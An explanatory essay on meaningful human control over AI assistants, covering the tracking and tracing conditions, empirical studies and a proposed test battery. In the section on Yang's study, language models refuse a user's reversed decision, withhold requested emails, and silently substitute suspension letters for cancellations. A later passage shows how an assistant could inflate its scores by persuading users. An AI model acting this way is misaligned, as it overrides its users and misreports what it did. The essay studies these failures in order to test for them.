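The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They noted that a person can be "in the loop" without having real control, for example if their whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

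The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people who act through machines.

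The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an assistant that always does the usual thing can have a perfect record if its users have never wanted anything else.

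The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

Like tracking, mutual information between goals and outcomes concerns how outcomes vary with what people want. But it weights each goal by how often people have it, doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, and has no counterpart to tracing.

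### Whose reasons count?

Neither condition requires the user to be in control. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws even if its passenger interprets them unusually, and in doing so it tracks the reasons of legislators. A system under meaningful human control can also behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon is under her control, which is partly why she is to blame. Deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgment, so two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

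In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an objection from Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track reasons that count in favour of an action, not just those that motivate someone. But some of these reasons, such as a reason to prevent suffering, may apply to everyone. If a system responds to such a reason, we can't tell from tracking alone whose control it is under. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles connect such reasons to particular people. A research leader has a duty to mentor her own students, so an AI agent that protects time for them is tracking her reasons. They accept that the reply works only where someone has such a role.

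Reasons also range from short-term to long-term. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, distinguishes operational reasons such as steering, tactical ones such as overtaking, strategic ones such as getting home, and moral ones such as respecting regulations. A system can follow the short-term reasons and still fail the long-term ones. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings on a research leader's behalf. It has a good reason for each refusal, such as the slot already being taken, but most of the refusals go to students because they tend to ask at short notice.

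Suppose students send 30 of the week's 100 requests, and the secretary declines 15 of theirs (50%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Its user would never have approved this disparity, but a test that checks one decision at a time would miss it. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down her purposes, limits and priorities in advance, along with the situations in which the secretary must consult her, and revise them after inspecting the pattern of its decisions. This also makes tracking easier to test, since she can change a priority and see whether the secretary's behaviour changes with it.

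### Drivers who felt understood

*Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, translates the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. The system should operate only within clear practical and moral limits. People and the system should have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. People should have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Each action should be linked to someone who knows they are responsible for it.

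In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people in a driving simulator questions based on the last three properties. The drivers overtook other vehicles on a two-lane road, and in every trial with automated steering, the automation steered toward a motorcycle without warning. In one design, the driver and the automation steered together, while in the other the automation gave way when the driver applied enough force.

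The researchers predicted 15 links between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but confirmed only one: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failures reported more control. The sample was small and came from one university community, so the study may have missed some real links.

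The confirmed link is not evidence of tracking either, because the automation followed a pre-recorded path with fixed settings and couldn't have understood anyone. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering could make drivers feel understood without any intelligence or adaptation.

### Equal bits, different control

In each row below, two people choose between two options. Both pick each option equally often and always get the one they pick, so every choice conveys 1 bit.

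| What differs | More control | Less control |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Accepting or refusing a job | Choosing between two fonts |
| Understanding | A manager reads each contract, then approves or rejects it | A manager presses whichever button lights up |
| Reversibility | The user can restore a deleted file for a month | Deletion is permanent |
| Responsibility | The manager knows the software's limits and answers for its decisions | The manager answers for its decisions but overestimates the software |
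| Ownership | The user worked out what they wanted | The assistant manipulated the user into wanting it |

If the light is always right about the contracts, the two managers make identical decisions, and nobody could tell from the record which one reads the contracts. If the light fails, only the manager who reads them will still reject the bad ones. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies the same idea to AI-assisted research, where tracing depends on whether the person directing the work understood the result and endorses it as their own. Someone who sends an AI-written letter without reading it does not meet that standard, even if the letter is exactly what they wanted.

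Over the whole month, the number of bits is the same whether or not a user can restore deleted files, since each file ends up either deleted or kept. But if 5% of deletions are mistakes and a user who can restore files notices four in five of them in time, only 1% of deletions remain wrong. Empowerment differs between the two users if researchers calculate it again after a deletion, when the user who can restore the file still has 1 bit and the other has none. So a bit count can cover part of reversibility if researchers measure at the right moment.

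Responsibility is harder to measure in bits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the tracing condition requires. Training the commanders could fix this without changing their orders, and in that case no measure of the signals between person and machine could detect the improvement.

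### Before people know what they want

The last row of the table assumes that the user has a definite goal. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often turn to an assistant before they have a definite goal. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room. In one of their examples, a burnt-out person asks for advice on being more productive. An assistant that readily gives this advice follows the request without addressing the burnout.

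They describe three ways in which this can go wrong and propose a measure for each. Anchoring is when the assistant's early suggestions constrain what the user goes on to consider. They would measure it by how closely the final result resembles the assistant's earlier replies. Premature execution is when the assistant commits to a result before the user has a clear goal. Its score adds up, over the conversation,

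commitment × (1 − clarity of the user's goal) × revision needed afterwards

If the assistant writes a nearly complete essay (commitment 0.9) for a user with a vague idea (clarity 0.2), who then spends 30 minutes revising it, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × 30 = 21.6. If the user had a clear goal (clarity 0.9) and made the same revision, the score would be 2.7. False satisfaction is how much a user's satisfaction drops between the end of the conversation and a later date.

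Jo and colleagues proposed these measures but haven't validated them. The anchoring score would also be high for someone who knew what they wanted and got it on the first try. Still, the measures address the assistant's influence on the user's goals, which goal revelation can't do because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the assistant has no effect on how likely each goal is.

Jo and colleagues want assistants to help people develop their goals before carrying them out. They acknowledge that this could be paternalistic, because many users prefer quick answers and some don't want an assistant that makes them reflect.

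### When the assistant remembers too well

People also change their minds after a goal has formed. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what assistants do when a user's new instruction contradicts a long conversation. Six language models each spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new one. The models wrote the document in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation, and they fulfilled all 130.

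Of the 197 finished documents, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory language. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. Another 36 were emails that only postponed the stock market listing, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email.

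Yang then studied the effect on people, using scripted replies instead of a live model. In the scenario, 360 participants first promoted an investment with the assistant's help, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote the letter as requested, and 53 sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it didn't point out the change. Fifty-two sent a letter, but only seven of the letters cancelled the investment. This group was no more likely than the first to say the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

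The second assistant's success rate depends on when researchers ask about the goal. Judged by the original instruction, it succeeded for 7 of 60 people, or 12%. But 34 of the 45 who sent the suspension letter later said they finally wanted suspension, which raises the rate to at least 57%. The other 11 still wanted to cancel. The letter doesn't explain every change of mind, since 43% of the people whose assistant had obeyed also came to prefer suspension, compared with 70% of the second assistant's users. The stakes were imaginary and participants couldn't edit the letter directly, so people with their own money at risk might have caught the switch to suspension more often.

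An assistant could improve its information score in the same way. Suppose travellers want one of four complicated train journeys, each equally often. The assistant books the right journey half the time and otherwise shows the same error message, so goal revelation is 1 bit and the success rate is 50%. If it talks each traveller into one of four package holidays, each equally often, and always books the right one, goal revelation is 2 bits and the success rate is 100%. Nobody gets the train journey they originally wanted, but both scores double because the researchers recorded the travellers' goals after the assistant had changed them.

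Persuasion is not always manipulation. A traveller may be grateful to learn that the railway line is closed. Putting an earlier goal first is not always wrong either. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had authorised it to hold him to the earlier rule, whereas the investors in Yang's experiment had given no such permission.

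### Several tests instead of one number

A measure in bits can be useful without covering all of this, just as a speedometer is useful without showing how much fuel is left. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) propose judging the information, goals and actions of people and machines separately. They note, however, that nobody has yet shown that these qualities are independent or how to measure them reliably.

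The battery below is a synthesis of existing proposals. Nobody has validated it as a whole.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Assign varied goals, including rare ones | An assistant that succeeds only with common requests |
| Record the outcome for each goal | Success no better than chance, or systematically wrong outcomes |
| Repeat the tasks without the user's input | Success that comes from the assistant's guesses |
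| Weight each error by its cost | Rare but serious failures |
| Reverse an instruction or press stop midway | An assistant that can't be redirected |
| Ask users whether they endorse the result | Outcomes that match the request but not what the user cares about |

The first three tests let researchers calculate goal attainment and mutual information, and separate the user's influence from the assistant's guesses. The fourth can reverse a ranking of assistants because it accounts for the cost of mistakes. Suppose one assistant makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, each costing $10, while another makes 10, two of which each send $5,000 to the wrong account. The first has cost its users $500 and the second at least $10,000. Someone has to choose the costs, and users may disagree about them, but leaving them out treats all mistakes as equally bad.

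Yang's experiment shows why testers running the reversal test should read the finished work instead of only checking that it exists. They should also include cases like the programmer's, in which the user has asked the assistant to keep to an earlier rule. Extra confirmation also has a drawback. When Yang's assistant first asked whether participants wanted to hear its view, only 61% sent their letter, compared with 88% when it just obeyed. Frequent checks therefore make most sense where mistakes are serious or permanent.

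Endorsement is the hardest of the six to interpret, because a persuasive assistant can produce it too. Testers could have people write down what they want before starting, then ask them about the result immediately and again a few weeks later. If a person's answers differ, the testers would need to find out whether the person learned something or the assistant wore them down.

Even the full battery does not measure responsibility. To check tracing, someone would have to identify the person responsible for the assistant and find out what that person knows about its limits.
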